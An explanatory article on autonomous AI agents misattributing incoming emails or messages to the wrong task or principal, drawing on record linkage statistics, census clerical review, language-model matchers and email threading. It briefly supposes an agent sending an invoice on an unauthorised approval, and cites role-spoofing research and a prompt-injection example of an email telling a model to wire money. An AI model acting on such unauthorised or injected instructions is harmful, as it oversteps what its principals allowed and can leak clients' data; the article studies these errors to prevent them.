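# When autonomous agents attach incoming events to the wrong task or principal

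## What it means to attach an event to a task or a person

An autonomous agent is a language model that carries out a task without a person directing each step. It works in a loop, which Anthropic describes as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input. Some agents run for days and keep many tasks open at once. An event is anything that reaches an agent while it is running, such as an email, a chat message, an alert or a notice that a background job has finished. The agent has to decide which of its tasks each event belongs to and, if the event is an instruction, whose instruction it is.

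An assistant of this sort might work for a small architecture practice with 40 open jobs. An email arrives from an unfamiliar address: "Approved, please send the revised invoice." It gives no job number and quotes no earlier message. Three jobs have a revised invoice waiting to go out, one to a hotel, one to a school, and one to a couple extending their house. Maria Lund, who runs the practice, has told the assistant that no revised invoice goes out until she has approved the new amount.

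The agent needs to determine the email's workstream (which invoice it refers to) and its sender's authority (whether that person may release the invoice). A workstream, such as the hotel's invoice, is a continuing piece of work with its own history, goal and permissions, to which later events may belong. Authority lies with principals, the people or organisations whose instructions the agent should follow, within set limits. Lund is a principal for all 40 jobs, while her bookkeeper might be one only for payment reminders.

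The assistant can get one answer right and the other wrong. Suppose the hotel's building manager wrote the email to approve the new figure on the hotel's invoice. An assistant that files his email under the hotel job has found the right workstream. If it then sends the invoice, it has made a mistake about authority, because the approval came from him, not Lund. Now suppose Lund wrote the email herself, from a private address, just after checking the hotel's figures. The assistant works out who she is and correctly concludes that she may release any invoice in the office, but it sends the school's invoice instead of the hotel's.

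Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, describe a purer case, in which the speaker is known and only the task is wrong. Their voice assistant keeps several background tasks running while it talks. A user planning a game night has asked it for a small browser game and a snack plan, and then says, "make it sixty dollars." There is only one user and one microphone, so it is clear who gave the instruction, but a badly coordinated assistant may still change the game instead of the snack budget. Wang and colleagues call this misbinding, and note that it happens even when the speech recognition is accurate and every background worker reasons correctly about its own request. They attribute it to the work and the conversation moving at different speeds, which can leave the assistant making decisions from an incomplete or outdated view of what is in progress.

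The two questions also depend on each other. A sender's authority usually depends on the workstream. The hotel's finance director can decide what the hotel will pay but has no say over the school. Evidence about the sender also helps identify the workstream, since someone who works for the hotel is probably writing about the hotel. This is useful, but it can lead to circular reasoning if the assistant guesses that the email concerns the hotel, infers that the sender must be someone at the hotel, and then treats that inference as confirmation of the guess. The assistant ends up confident about both the workstream and the sender with hardly any evidence for either.

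### What the agent can do with an event

Picking one of the three invoices is only one of the moves open to the assistant. It can:

- attach the email to one existing workstream, such as the hotel's invoice;
- open a new workstream, if the sender turns out to want something that is not among the 40 jobs;
- attach the email to several workstreams, if, say, Lund meant all three invoices;
- hold the email and change nothing until more evidence comes in;
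- ask Lund, or the sender, which invoice the email refers to.

*Jarvis* shows how software can give such a choice to a model. The system keeps a record of every live task and its current version. When the user speaks, the software uses that record to list the available operations, such as "refine the snack plan, version 1" or "refine the game, version 3", and a separate decision model assigns each one a probability. Code then checks that the chosen version is still current before changing anything. If one sentence contains several requests, the system splits it and handles each part separately. If no operation is likely enough, every task stays as it was, and a worker either answers the user or asks one specific question. Holding an event has no real equivalent in this design because a person in a live conversation is waiting for a reply, whereas an email can usually wait an hour.

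If the assistant asks about every message on 40 jobs to be safe, Lund still has to do most of the work. How sure it should be before acting depends on how hard the action is to undo. It should be surer before sending an invoice than before adding a note to a file.

### False matches and missed matches

A false match is an event attached to a workstream or person it does not belong to. If the assistant attaches Lund's approval to the school job, the school receives an invoice that nobody has approved. It is worse if the assistant also mixes up the files and sends the school's invoice to the hotel, because the hotel then learns what another client pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it context leakage when one principal's data appears in another principal's context. It attributes part of the risk to the fact that most language models are trained on conversations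 with a single user, so an agent that serves several people in one context has no reliable internal model of which information belongs to whom.

A missed match occurs when the agent treats an event as new or unrelated although it belongs to an existing workstream. Here the assistant might set the email aside as unrelated and leave the hotel's invoice unsent for three weeks. Or it might open a new job, draw up a second invoice, and bill the hotel twice.

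A missed match often leads the agent to do nothing, which is harmless only when no action is needed. If the email had said "Stop, the figure is wrong", an assistant that failed to connect it with the hotel job would have let the wrong figure go out. Short replies are especially easy to miss. A bare "yes" states no goal and makes sense only as the answer to a pending question, so Wang and colleagues built their system to attach such a reply to the service already under way.

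Wang and colleagues' tests also show how guarding against wrong operations can lead to more missed matches. They gave the same options and context to their specialised decision model and to two general language models, then replayed each model's decisions in the running system 256 times (64 cases, with the old background work finishing at four different moments). The specialised model applied the right operation to the right task, and touched no other task, in 252 replays. The general models did so in 220 and 160. Each model's threshold had been set to keep wrong operations at or below 1% on a separate set of cases, so much of the shortfall is probably missed matches, where a general model's confidence in the request was too low to apply it. The test is small, was written by the system's own designers, and is weak evidence about email, but it does suggest that listing the right options is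 not enough to make the choice easy.

One mistake can also produce both errors. If the agent attaches Lund's approval of the hotel invoice to the school job, the school job gains an event that doesn't belong to it, and the hotel job never receives the approval. Lund may discover that the school invoice went out by mistake without noticing that the hotel invoice is still waiting.

### Guaranteed and inferred links

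Some events arrive with an identifier that the platform guarantees. A workplace chat service attaches a user ID and a thread ID to each message, and the sender cannot change them by rewording the message. A payment service can sign its webhooks, the automatic calls to another program when something happens, so that the receiving program can check where they came from. Ordinary code can read the IDs and check the signatures without using a language model.

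The agent must infer other links from names, wording or timing, which are all it has for the architects' email. "Revised invoice" fits three jobs. The hotel's new figures circulated in the office an hour ago, which makes the hotel more likely, but a signature might point to someone else. Each clue changes the linkage confidence, the estimated probability that the event belongs to a given workstream or principal, but none is conclusive.

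A guaranteed identifier is useful only for the specific fact it establishes. A user ID can establish that Lund's account sent a message without showing which of the 40 jobs the message concerns. A thread ID establishes where somebody posted a message, but people do reopen old threads to raise new subjects. A signed webhook that reports payment of a numbered invoice identifies the workstream but doesn't approve anything, so an agent that took it as permission to start the next phase of building work would be acting on the right job without authority.

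Some links are also stated explicitly without any platform guaranteeing them. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests a model on several tasks at once and lets it switch to another task while a function call is unfinished. Each call must carry the ID of the task it serves, so software can match the result to its task without guessing from the content. But the model writes the ID, so if it names the wrong task when it makes the call, the software will deliver the result to that task.

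### Neighbouring problems

People who hear about such errors tend to blame a more familiar problem. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) describes a coding assistant that mistook its own messages for the user's. Commenters told him he should not have given it so much access. Dwyer replied that this missed the point, and that the error was distinct from both hallucination and a lack of permission boundaries.

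The invoice example shows how matching an email to the right job differs from having permission to act. Sending invoices is the assistant's job, and if Lund withdrew that permission, the right invoices would stop along with the wrong one. Tighter permissions are worth having because they limit the damage a false match can do, but they do not help the assistant decide which job an email concerns.

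Hallucination is harder to distinguish from this error because researchers define it in different ways. In the ordinary sense, a model hallucinates when it makes something up. The assistant here doesn't, since the email, the invoices and Lund's rule are all real. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of agents, uses a wider definition that covers actions unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent observes. If the history plainly shows that the email answers a question about the hotel, sending the school's invoice would count as hallucination under this definition. But the history often fits more than one job, and an agent can then be faithful to all three and still choose the wrong job.

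Prompt injection requires an attacker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) defines the indirect form as malicious input from an external source, typically a tool's output, that makes a model act in ways its user or designers did not intend. Its example is an email containing an instruction to wire money to a given account. The architects' email also contains an instruction, but an honest person wrote it for an honest purpose, so a filter for malicious text would rightly let it through. Even when the event is not malicious, the action is permitted and the model's reasoning is sound, the event may belong to a different task or principal.

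### How events reach the model

A language model receives events through its harness, the software that collects them, assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls the model requests. As Edelman and colleagues explain, the whole current conversation, including messages, tool calls and tool outputs, becomes a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A template marks where each message begins and gives it a role such as user, assistant or tool. Labels like these have to identify the task or person each event belongs to, or the model has to infer it from the text.

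The choice of label matters because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, bases a message's authority on its role, which the application sets. Instructions in user messages carry authority, while tool outputs and quoted text have none unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. Yet the document also says the user role can hold either input from end users or "a catch-all for data we want to provide ..." OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

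One harness might paste the architects' email into a user message, which gives the hotel's building manager the same standing as Lund. Another might deliver it as the output of a mail tool, in which case even Lund's approval would carry no authority by default. She could fix this by telling the assistant in advance to act on approvals she sends by email. Such an email would then be evidence that her condition has been met, but the assistant would still have to work out who wrote it and which invoice it concerns.

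Standard roles do not separate one colleague from another, either. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no separate roles for different end users in the interfaces they tested, so they labeled each person's words with their name within one user message. The model has to track who is speaking and what each person may decide. Yang and colleagues argue that in real use this authority should come from an explicit policy that people can audit, based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent.

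When labels give little information about who sent a message, models rely on other cues. Edelman and colleagues found that models judge who said what partly from the structure around a message and partly from its style and meaning. For instance, a short instruction looks like something a user would write, while a block of structured data looks like tool output. A short instruction such as "Approved, please send the revised invoice" would therefore look like a user's message no matter who sent it.

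The position of an event in the text can also mislead. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that today's agents follow a sequential cycle of reading, thinking and replying or calling tools, while many real uses bring in new inputs during another task. The email may therefore arrive just after several pages about the school's drawings, which are unrelated to it. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant when they cannot tell a follow-up from a change of subject, while allowing for common-sense cues such as the time between messages. That is a sensible default in a chat with one person about one thing. But an assistant with 40 open jobs has 40 earlier contexts, and the most recent may only be the one it was working on when the email came in.

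## Record linkage: matching records that share no identifier

Statisticians faced a version of the assistant's problem long before agents existed. Record linkage means deciding which records in separate files describe the same person, household or firm when the records share no identifying number. Its methods combine several weak clues into one probability and include a rule for when a person should decide instead of the computer.

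Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, wanted to find out whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than other families. British Columbia kept its birth and marriage records on punched cards, so a computer could assemble the families if it could match each birth to the parents' marriage. The team used 34,138 births from 1955 and 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. Both sets of cards gave surnames, initials, birthplaces and, for about half of the marriages, ages, but in about a tenth of the pairs that truly belonged together, at least one of the six main items disagreed.

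For each item, the team divided the rate of agreement in pairs of records that belong together by the rate in pairs matched by chance. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio was the item's score, in units they called binits. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour of a link equal 4 binits, and odds of about 1,000 to 1 equal 10. Because the scores were logarithms, the computer could combine the evidence by adding them. Agreement on a common value added little to the total. If two records both list a husband and wife born in British Columbia, that is only weak evidence that they describe the same couple, but if both list him as born in Switzerland and her in New Zealand, they very probably do.

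The computer found about 98.3% of the genuine links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false. Extra fields helped even when they were imperfect. In a sample with 2,174 genuine links, adding ages to the scores reduced the number of false links from 26 to 4. Some cases stayed hard because the fields barely differed, as when two brothers had married two sisters. An assistant has the same difficulty when one client has two jobs open. In a 1967 article, Newcombe compared the computer to a clerk who files incoming letters from people who misspell their surnames and write from unusual addresses.

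### The decision rule

At Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this practice a mathematical form. Their theory needs two numbers for each field: m, the chance that the field agrees when two records belong together, and u, the chance that it agrees when they do not. For the architects' assistant, the two records are an email and an open job. Suppose it compares them on three fields, with these illustrative values:

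| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's domain is the client's | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 (+4.2 binits) | 0.105 (−3.2) |
| Email quotes the job's invoice number | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 (+5.9) | 0.404 (−1.3) |
| Email arrives within a day of the agent's last message on the job | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 (+2.8) | 0.333 (−1.6) |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a field's agreement or disagreement is if two records belong together than if they do not. It is m/u when the field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it disagrees, and its base-2 logarithm is the match weight. If the fields are independent within matching pairs, and also within non-matching pairs, the ratios multiply and the weights add. An email that agrees with a job on all three fields therefore has a ratio of 18 × 60 × 7 = 7,560, or a total weight of 12.9 bits.

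Fellegi and Sunter's rule compares the ratio with two thresholds. It classifies a pair as a link if the ratio is above the upper threshold, a non-link if it is below the lower one, and a possible link if it is in between. A person then decides the possible links in clerical review.

The user of the rule fixes two error limits in advance, and these determine the thresholds. One caps the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may link. The other caps the share of matching pairs that it may reject. Three fields give only eight patterns of agreement, so the whole rule fits in a table. Here Lund has set the limits at 0.05% and 4%:

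| Domain | Number | Timing | Share of matching pairs | Share of non-matching pairs | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | agrees | 37.8% | 0.005% | 7,560 | link |
| agrees | agrees | – | 16.2% | 0.045% | 360 | link |
| agrees | – | agrees | 25.2% | 0.495% | 51 | possible link |
| – | agrees | agrees | 4.2% | 0.095% | 44 | possible link |
| agrees | – | – | 10.8% | 4.455% | 2.4 | possible link |
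| – | agrees | – | 1.8% | 0.855% | 2.1 | possible link |
| – | – | agrees | 2.8% | 9.405% | 0.30 | non-link |
| – | – | – | 1.2% | 84.645% | 0.014 | non-link |

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, at given error limits, no other rule using the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs undecided than theirs. Declaring a pattern a link settles its share of the matching pairs, but uses up some of the allowance for false links in proportion to its share of the non-matching pairs. The rule therefore starts with the patterns that have the highest ratio of matching share to non-matching share. It chooses non-links in the same way, starting from the lowest ratio, and leaves the pairs in between for a person to decide. Fellegi and Sunter point out that this is the likelihood ratio test of classical statistics.

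The proof assumes that m and u are known, that the fields are given, and that the computer compares every pair. Winkler (1993), in *Matching and Record Linkage*, a US Census Bureau guide, warns that the rule's optimality depends heavily on how accurate the estimates of m and u are.

A rule that leaves the fewest undecided pairs can still leave many. Each email that belongs to one job forms 39 non-matching pairs with the other jobs. At Lund's limits, 1,000 such emails would produce about 20 false links (1,000 × 39 × 0.0005), and she would have to review an average of 2.7 pairs per email. Three fields provide too little evidence for limits that tight. The theorem also doesn't determine what the limits should be, because that depends on what a wrong invoice costs.

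### One email and 40 jobs

The rule treats each pair separately, but the assistant has to choose among 40 jobs and the possibility that the email is about something new. It can use Bayes' theorem to choose. Each explanation starts with a prior, its probability before the email is read. The assistant multiplies each prior by that explanation's likelihood ratio, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. If each job has a prior of 0.02, new work has the remaining 0.2. New work has a likelihood ratio of 1 because the ratios already measure each job against chance agreement.

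Suppose an email comes from the hotel's domain, quotes its invoice number and arrives a few hours after the assistant last wrote about the hotel job. None of the other 39 jobs matches the email on domain, invoice number or timing.

- The hotel job: 0.02 × 7,560 = 151.2
- New work: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- The other 39 jobs together: 39 × 0.02 × 0.014 = 0.011

The linkage confidence for the hotel job is 151.2 / (151.2 + 0.2 + 0.011), or about 0.999.

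If the email has no invoice number, the hotel becomes less likely. In this example, 40% of the emails that belong to a job do not quote its number, against 99% of those that don't belong, so the missing number counts slightly against the hotel. Its figure becomes 0.02 × 18 × 0.404 × 7 = 1.018, and its probability is 1.018 / (1.018 + 0.2 + 0.011), or about 0.83. Nearly all of the rest goes to new work. Fellegi and Sunter would give a missing entry no weight, assuming that blanks are equally common in matching and non-matching pairs, and the probability would then be 0.92. The right choice depends on whether this practice's clients usually quote the number when they write about an invoice.

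Now suppose the practice has two jobs for the hotel, the assistant wrote about both that morning, and the email again quotes no number. Each job now scores 1.018, so each has a probability of 1.018 / (1.018 + 1.018 + 0.2 + 0.011), or about 0.45. The assistant can be 91% sure that the email concerns one of the hotel's jobs without being able to tell which. More evidence that the sender works for the hotel would raise each job's probability towards 0.5 but never past it. To tell the jobs apart, the assistant needs a clue that fits one better than the other. A threshold on the match weight alone would miss the problem, because both jobs have the same weight and would pass or fail together.

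The email that Lund's assistant received came from an unfamiliar address and quoted no number. Even if the assistant had written to all three clients that day, this model would assign each of their jobs a probability of less than 0.03 and new work about 0.88. A person would see that this is wrong, because the email asks for "the revised invoice" and three jobs have one waiting. The phrase does not affect the model's result because none of its fields covers it. A fourth field, for whether the job has a revised invoice pending, would raise the probability of all three jobs but would not show which one the email is about.

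All these figures concern the workstream and do not show whether the sender may release an invoice. If anything, a match on the hotel's domain is evidence that the sender is not Lund.

### Estimating m and u without labels

The assistant's operator could count how often each field agrees if someone had already sorted a few thousand emails into the right jobs, but usually nobody has. Fellegi and Sunter showed that unsorted data are enough if there are three independent fields. Counting how often the fields agree, singly and in combination, gives seven equations for seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u, and the number of true matches.

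For more fields, Winkler recommends general methods such as expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts with a guess at m, u and the share of pairs that match, and uses these to calculate each pair's probability of being a match, as above. It then re-estimates m and u, counting a pair with probability 0.83 as 0.83 of a match and 0.17 of a non-match. It repeats both steps with the new values until they stop changing. Winkler says that EM converged quickly in the record linkage work he describes.

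EM only divides the pairs into two groups that the fields separate well, so somebody still has to check that the groups are matches and non-matches. Fellegi and Sunter also caution that estimates made from the data vary a great deal unless the files are large, and a small practice's mailbox is not large. Pairing emails with jobs at random is a simpler way to estimate u. Almost none of these pairs are true matches, so the share that agree on a field is close to u.

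The independence assumption causes bigger problems. Suppose the operator adds a field for whether the sender's email signature names the client. People who write from the hotel's domain nearly always sign as hotel staff, so the signature adds almost no information. But if the model treats it as independent evidence with another ratio of 18, the probability for the email without an invoice number rises from 0.83 to 0.99. Fellegi and Sunter accept that the weights can lose their meaning as probabilities when fields are dependent, but believe that linking still works well if the files contain enough identifying information. That helps a statistician who needs the likeliest pairs ranked first, but an agent that will send an invoice at 0.99 and ask at 0.83 needs the probability to be accurate.

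Using a single u for each field can also mislead, because agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give each surname its own weight, which is higher for rarer names. Email domains need individual weights too. If the hotel's manager uses a public mail provider that a quarter of all senders share, the ratio for the domain is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 instead of 18. The probability of the hotel job then falls from 0.83 to about 0.49, even if no other client writes from that provider.

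### Blocking

Comparing every possible pair of records quickly becomes impossible as lists grow. Two lists of 300,000 businesses each make 90 billion pairs, and Winkler notes that considering only pairs with the same postal code can cut this to 30 million. This technique, called blocking, uses a quick test to choose which pairs to score and skips the rest.

Newcombe and colleagues blocked on both spouses' surnames, reducing each to a phonetic code of one letter and three digits so that most spelling variants would match. Nearly 80% of the coded surname pairs in the marriage file occurred only once, which left very few marriages to compare with each birth. However, if a misspelling changed either code, the computer never compared the birth with the true marriage. The team missed an estimated 1.72% of true links. Blocking accounted for 1.6 percentage points of that, and the scoring, which relied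 on uncertain evidence from initials and birthplaces, accounted for only 0.12.

A good blocking field divides the file finely and rarely disagrees between the two records of a true pair. Newcombe (1967) scored fields by dividing their discriminating power, in binits, by the percentage of true pairs in which they disagree. The full spelling of a surname scored about 4, and its phonetic code scored about 10, because the code loses little discriminating power but removes most of the errors. Blocking several times on different fields also helps, since a pair lost in one pass can turn up in another. The 1959 team estimated that two more passes, each ignoring one of the surnames, would cut the share of true pairs lost from 1.6% to about 0.16%.

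With 40 jobs, the assistant can score all of them. An agent with thousands of old threads will probably search for a handful of candidates first and reason only about those, so the search serves as the blocking step. If it looks only at jobs whose client uses the sender's domain, the agent won't consider the right job when Lund sends an approval from her private address, however well it reasons about the candidates it finds.

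### Clerical review in a census

After the 2021 census in England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a separate survey of selected areas and matched its respondents to their census records to estimate how many people the census had missed (*Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales*, 2022). Because a false or missed match would directly distort the population estimate, ONS wanted at least 99.9% of its matches to be right and wanted to find at least 99.75% of the matches that existed.

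The linkage used strict rules on names, birth dates, sex and addresses alongside a Fellegi-Sunter score. Staff took their first estimates of m from pairs the strict rules had already matched, and estimated u from random pairs. The main blocking field was the postcode, on which over 98% of matches from the previous census had agreed. Five further passes used other combinations of postcodes.

People set the thresholds. In *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, Shipsey and Edwards (2021) planned to have reviewers classify pairs from across the whole range of scores. They would then set the upper threshold high enough to be certain that every pair above it was a match. In the data from the previous census, the zone between the thresholds ran from 15.5 to 27. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) reports that, in a related search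 for people who had responded to the census twice, a threshold set by clerical review reduced 38.8 million candidate pairs to about 930,000.

ONS reviewers checked every pair above the threshold that the strict rules had not also matched, because even the highest scores included a few false matches. Under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, by contrast, a pair with a high enough score is linked without review. An agent's operator has the same reason as ONS to be cautious, at least until reviewed cases show how often a score of 0.99 is correct in that mailbox.

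ONS employed 50 clerical matchers, including nine experts and four supervisors. Besides each record's main details, matchers could see further information such as occupation, marital status and alternative addresses, the rest of the household, and an image of the paper form. If they were unsure, they could pass the case to an expert. Matchers reviewed every pair twice, a third review settled any disagreement, and experts rechecked about 15% of the matches.

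The result reached 99.96% on both measures, beating both targets. People made 22,527 of the 448,386 matches, about 5%, but an estimated 146 of the 167 false ones. The error rate was 0.648% for clerical matches and 0.005% for automatic ones. People received only the cases that the software could not settle, so the difference does not show that they are worse at matching, and ONS says it could not have met both targets without them. Still, a link can be wrong even if a person approved it.

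Review is also slow. In a rehearsal, five matchers averaged from 17.7 to 53.7 decisions an hour, and some slowed down after lunch. At 30 an hour, reviewing each of those 22,527 matches twice would take about 1,500 hours, not counting the pairs that the reviewers rejected. Better software reduces the time needed. When the US Census Bureau removed duplicates from its farm mailing list in 1987, clerks spent 14,000 hours finding 450,000 of them. Winkler reports that in 1992, with software built on the Fellegi-Sunter model, they needed 6,500 hours to find 486,000. For Lund, reviewing 60 undecided emails a day at 30 an hour would take two hours.

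Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* describes an Indiana project in which two people judged each pair of health records, with at least 15,000 pairs per dataset. They disagreed on between 1.8% and 13.6% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. Disagreement was highest for links to federal death records, which had fewer fields to compare. One reviewer of that dataset disagreed with colleagues on 59% of pairs, possibly from clicking the wrong button, and only the second opinions and a third reviewer's deciding vote limited the resulting errors. In a smaller exercise described in *Designing a standard protocol for manually reviewing patient data demographics*, 15 people judged the same 200 pairs and all agreed on 155. Outlying reviewers caused 40 of the 45 disagreements.

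Reviewers' decisions seem to depend most on which fields they can see. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) judged difficult pairs themselves without knowing the answers. The set of fields shown affected their decisions more than the variety of pairs did, and they seemed to work from a mental picture of what a match looks like. If the assistant shows Lund an email and asks, "Is this the hotel?", she may well agree because it looks like the hotel. She would do better if the assistant listed all three pending invoices beside the email.

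These errors also affect evaluations of matching algorithms, which treat the same judgements as the correct answers. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) calls clerical review the "de facto proxy gold standard" for judging linkage quality. In the Indiana project, changing the verdicts on the disputed pairs noticeably changed the matching algorithm's apparent accuracy.

### Language models as matchers

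A language model can use the words "revised invoice", which the three fields don't capture. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares EnsembleLink, a matcher built on such models, with fastLink and Splink, two packages that apply the Fellegi-Sunter method. EnsembleLink did better on every benchmark except a set of North Carolina voter records in which some people had no match. The two packages ran with their default settings, and an expert might have got better results from them. The exception matters for an agent because an email about new work also has no match among the open jobs.

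*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) tests models on a task closer to the assistant's. The model receives a garbled description from a card payment, with about 20 candidate merchants, and must pick one or none. On 2,000 expert-labelled cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, picked an acceptable merchant in 95.9% of the cases that had one and wrongly picked a merchant in 2.6% of the cases that had none. It typically took 14 seconds a case, while models on a local workstation took 17 to 35 seconds. Raising the reasoning effort of three models made the median case 1.8 to 5 times slower, with no clear gain in accuracy.

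In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained record matchers 1,215 times, using models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The larger models did not consistently match records more accurately, and they tended to rely more on shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

Model prices also vary widely. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) studies a related task, linking names in text to entries in a reference database. The same 21 million tokens cost $4.55 with the cheapest model and $360.72 with the most expensive, which was only marginally more accurate than far cheaper ones. The difference hardly matters to an architecture practice, but it would to a statistical agency with 38.8 million candidate pairs.

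A model's accuracy does not determine whether its score can replace a match weight, and many matchers produce no score. Zhang and colleagues note that a generative model typically answers in words, such as yes or no, although software can derive a rough score from the probabilities the model assigned to those words.

When a matcher does give a score, it may be least reliable in uncertain cases, where an agent needs it most. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa, a small, older language model, after training it to match records. If a matcher is well calibrated, 80% of the pairs it scores at 0.8 should match. The average gap between the scores and the actual match rates was small, from 0.004 to 0.055 depending on the dataset, but almost all the scores were close to 0 or 1, and these dominate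 the average. When the researchers sorted the scores into narrow bands, the worst band on one set of product records was off by 0.93. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all the scores by one constant, reduced that gap only to 0.85. Bands with few pairs give noisy figures, so the exact size of the gap means little. Even so, a small average gap is almost no evidence that a score of 0.6 for an email is reliable.

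Low confidence in a match is also weak evidence that no match exists. Huang and colleagues had two models judge every case and kept the answers on which they agreed. Raising the confidence required to accept a merchant increased the accuracy of accepted merchants from 98.9% to 99.5%. Treating more of the low-confidence picks as "no match" reduced the accuracy of those verdicts from 93.4% to 88.6%. Similarly, if an assistant is only 60% sure that the email belongs to the hotel job, that doesn't mean the email is new work. The calculation for the 40 jobs gives new work its own probability, which depends on the evidence for it.

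Two models' verdicts are not independent either. At the stricter of those settings for "no match", one model wrongly rejected 88 of the 1,304 cases that had an acceptable merchant, and the other rejected 69. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would have been wrong on about 5 of the same cases (88 × 69 / 1,304), but they were both wrong on 46. Multiplying the two verdicts would therefore overstate the evidence, as it did with the domain and the signature. *CaRL-EM* (2026), which presents a cheaper way to match records with language models, recommends auditing and human review wherever the stakes are high.

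So a model's score cannot be used directly as a match weight. But an operator can derive a weight by treating the model's choice as another field and measuring its m and u on reviewed cases. In Huang and colleagues' test, Sonnet picked an acceptable merchant in 95.9% of the cases that had one and picked some merchant in 2.6% of the cases that had none. The ratio is about 37, which gives a weight of 5.2 binits, slightly less than the invoice number's weight in the architects' example. The operator could not just add the 4.2 binits for the sender's domain, because the model's input also includes the sender's address. Estimating their joint weight requires counting how often the model picks the right job, and how often a wrong one, among emails whose domain already agrees.

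## Rebuilding threads in email and group chat

An email reply usually contains the identifier of the message it answers, because the sender's mail software copies it. Record linkage, which is for records that share no identifier, is therefore often unnecessary. The architects' assistant can start with an email's headers, the lines of technical information above the text, and use names, wording and timing only if the headers don't show which message the email answers. Group chat is harder because people in a busy channel often reply without marking which message they are answering.

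### What the headers contain

MozillaWiki's *MailNews:Message Threading* lists the three headers that connect emails:

- Message-ID: a more or less unique identifier for the message;
- In-Reply-To: the Message-ID of the message that the sender is answering;
- References: the parent message's own References followed by the parent's Message-ID, which together list the message's ancestors in order.

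Suppose the assistant sends the hotel an invoice in a message with the ID h1. The manager's reply, h2, has h1 in both its In-Reply-To and References headers. If the assistant answers with h3, its References header is "h1 h2". A program can order the three messages from these headers without reading the text.

Mail software does not have to include any of these headers. A client who answers through a web form or an accounting system, or who starts a new email instead of pressing reply, may send a message with no link to the earlier thread. In-Reply-To can also be hard to read. Crispin and Murchison (2008) note in *Internet Message Access Protocol* (RFC 5256) that some software adds email addresses after the ID, and that programs have no good way to tell the two apart. Their method therefore reads References first and uses In-Reply-To only when References contains no valid ID.

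Even correct headers, like a thread ID in a chat service, show only where somebody replied, so a question about the hotel's car park can arrive attached to the hotel's invoice. The headers also don't establish who is writing, because the sender's own software fills them in. Anyone who has seen h1, including a colleague the manager forwarded it to, can put h1 in a References line.

### From headers to threads

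The usual way to turn these headers into threads comes from Jamie Zawinski, a programmer at Netscape. Zawinski (1997), in *message threading*, described the algorithm behind versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Netscape's mail program, which he called "in my humble but correct opinion, the best known". Apache Commons, a collection of free Java libraries, includes an implementation. RFC 5256 standardised a version of it so that a mail server can do the threading and send the result to the user's mail program. The standard version has six steps:

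1. Link the messages. The server goes through each message's References, makes each ID the parent of the next, and makes the last ID the parent of the message itself. If the mailbox has no message with a given ID, the server creates an empty placeholder for it. It never creates a link that would form a loop.
2. Find the first messages. Every message without a parent becomes the start of a thread.
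3. Remove the placeholders. The server deletes each one and moves its children up a level. It keeps a placeholder at the top of a thread if several messages hang from it, because they would otherwise fall apart into separate threads.
4. Sort the threads by the date of their first message.
5. Merge threads that have the same subject, ignoring prefixes such as "Re:" and "Fwd:".
6. Sort the messages within each thread by date.

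Some mail programs shorten a long References line, so neighbouring IDs in it are not always parent and child. The server therefore gives the most weight to the last ID, and if it conflicts with a parent the server assigned earlier, the server replaces that parent with the last ID.

The placeholders help when the recipient of a thread is missing one of its messages, which is common. In 2006, a developer of the mailing-list software Mailman described the problem in *Parsing and Rendering rfc8222*: one person posts to a list, another replies, the first answers privately, and the second then replies on the list again, so nobody else has the private message. Lund's assistant can have the same gap. The hotel manager writes to Lund and the assistant (m1), Lund replies to both (m2), the manager answers Lund alone (m3), and Lund copies the assistant in again on her next reply (m4). The References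 line of m4 is "m1 m2 m3". The server puts a placeholder where m3 should be, removes it in step 3, and correctly places m4 under m2. If Lund's mail program had supplied only In-Reply-To, the server would have only m3's ID. Lund's reply would then start a separate thread, and the assistant would have a missed match unless the subject line linked the reply to the original thread.

### Matching by subject line

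Step 5 is there for replies with missing or incomplete headers. It can repair a missed match, but it can also create a false one. Suppose the practice sends two invoices under the same plain subject, and the school's accounting system leaves out the headers when it replies:

| Email | Subject | References | Thread after step 4 | Thread after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice to hotel | Invoice | none | A | A |
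| 2. Hotel to practice | Re: Invoice | 1 | A | A |
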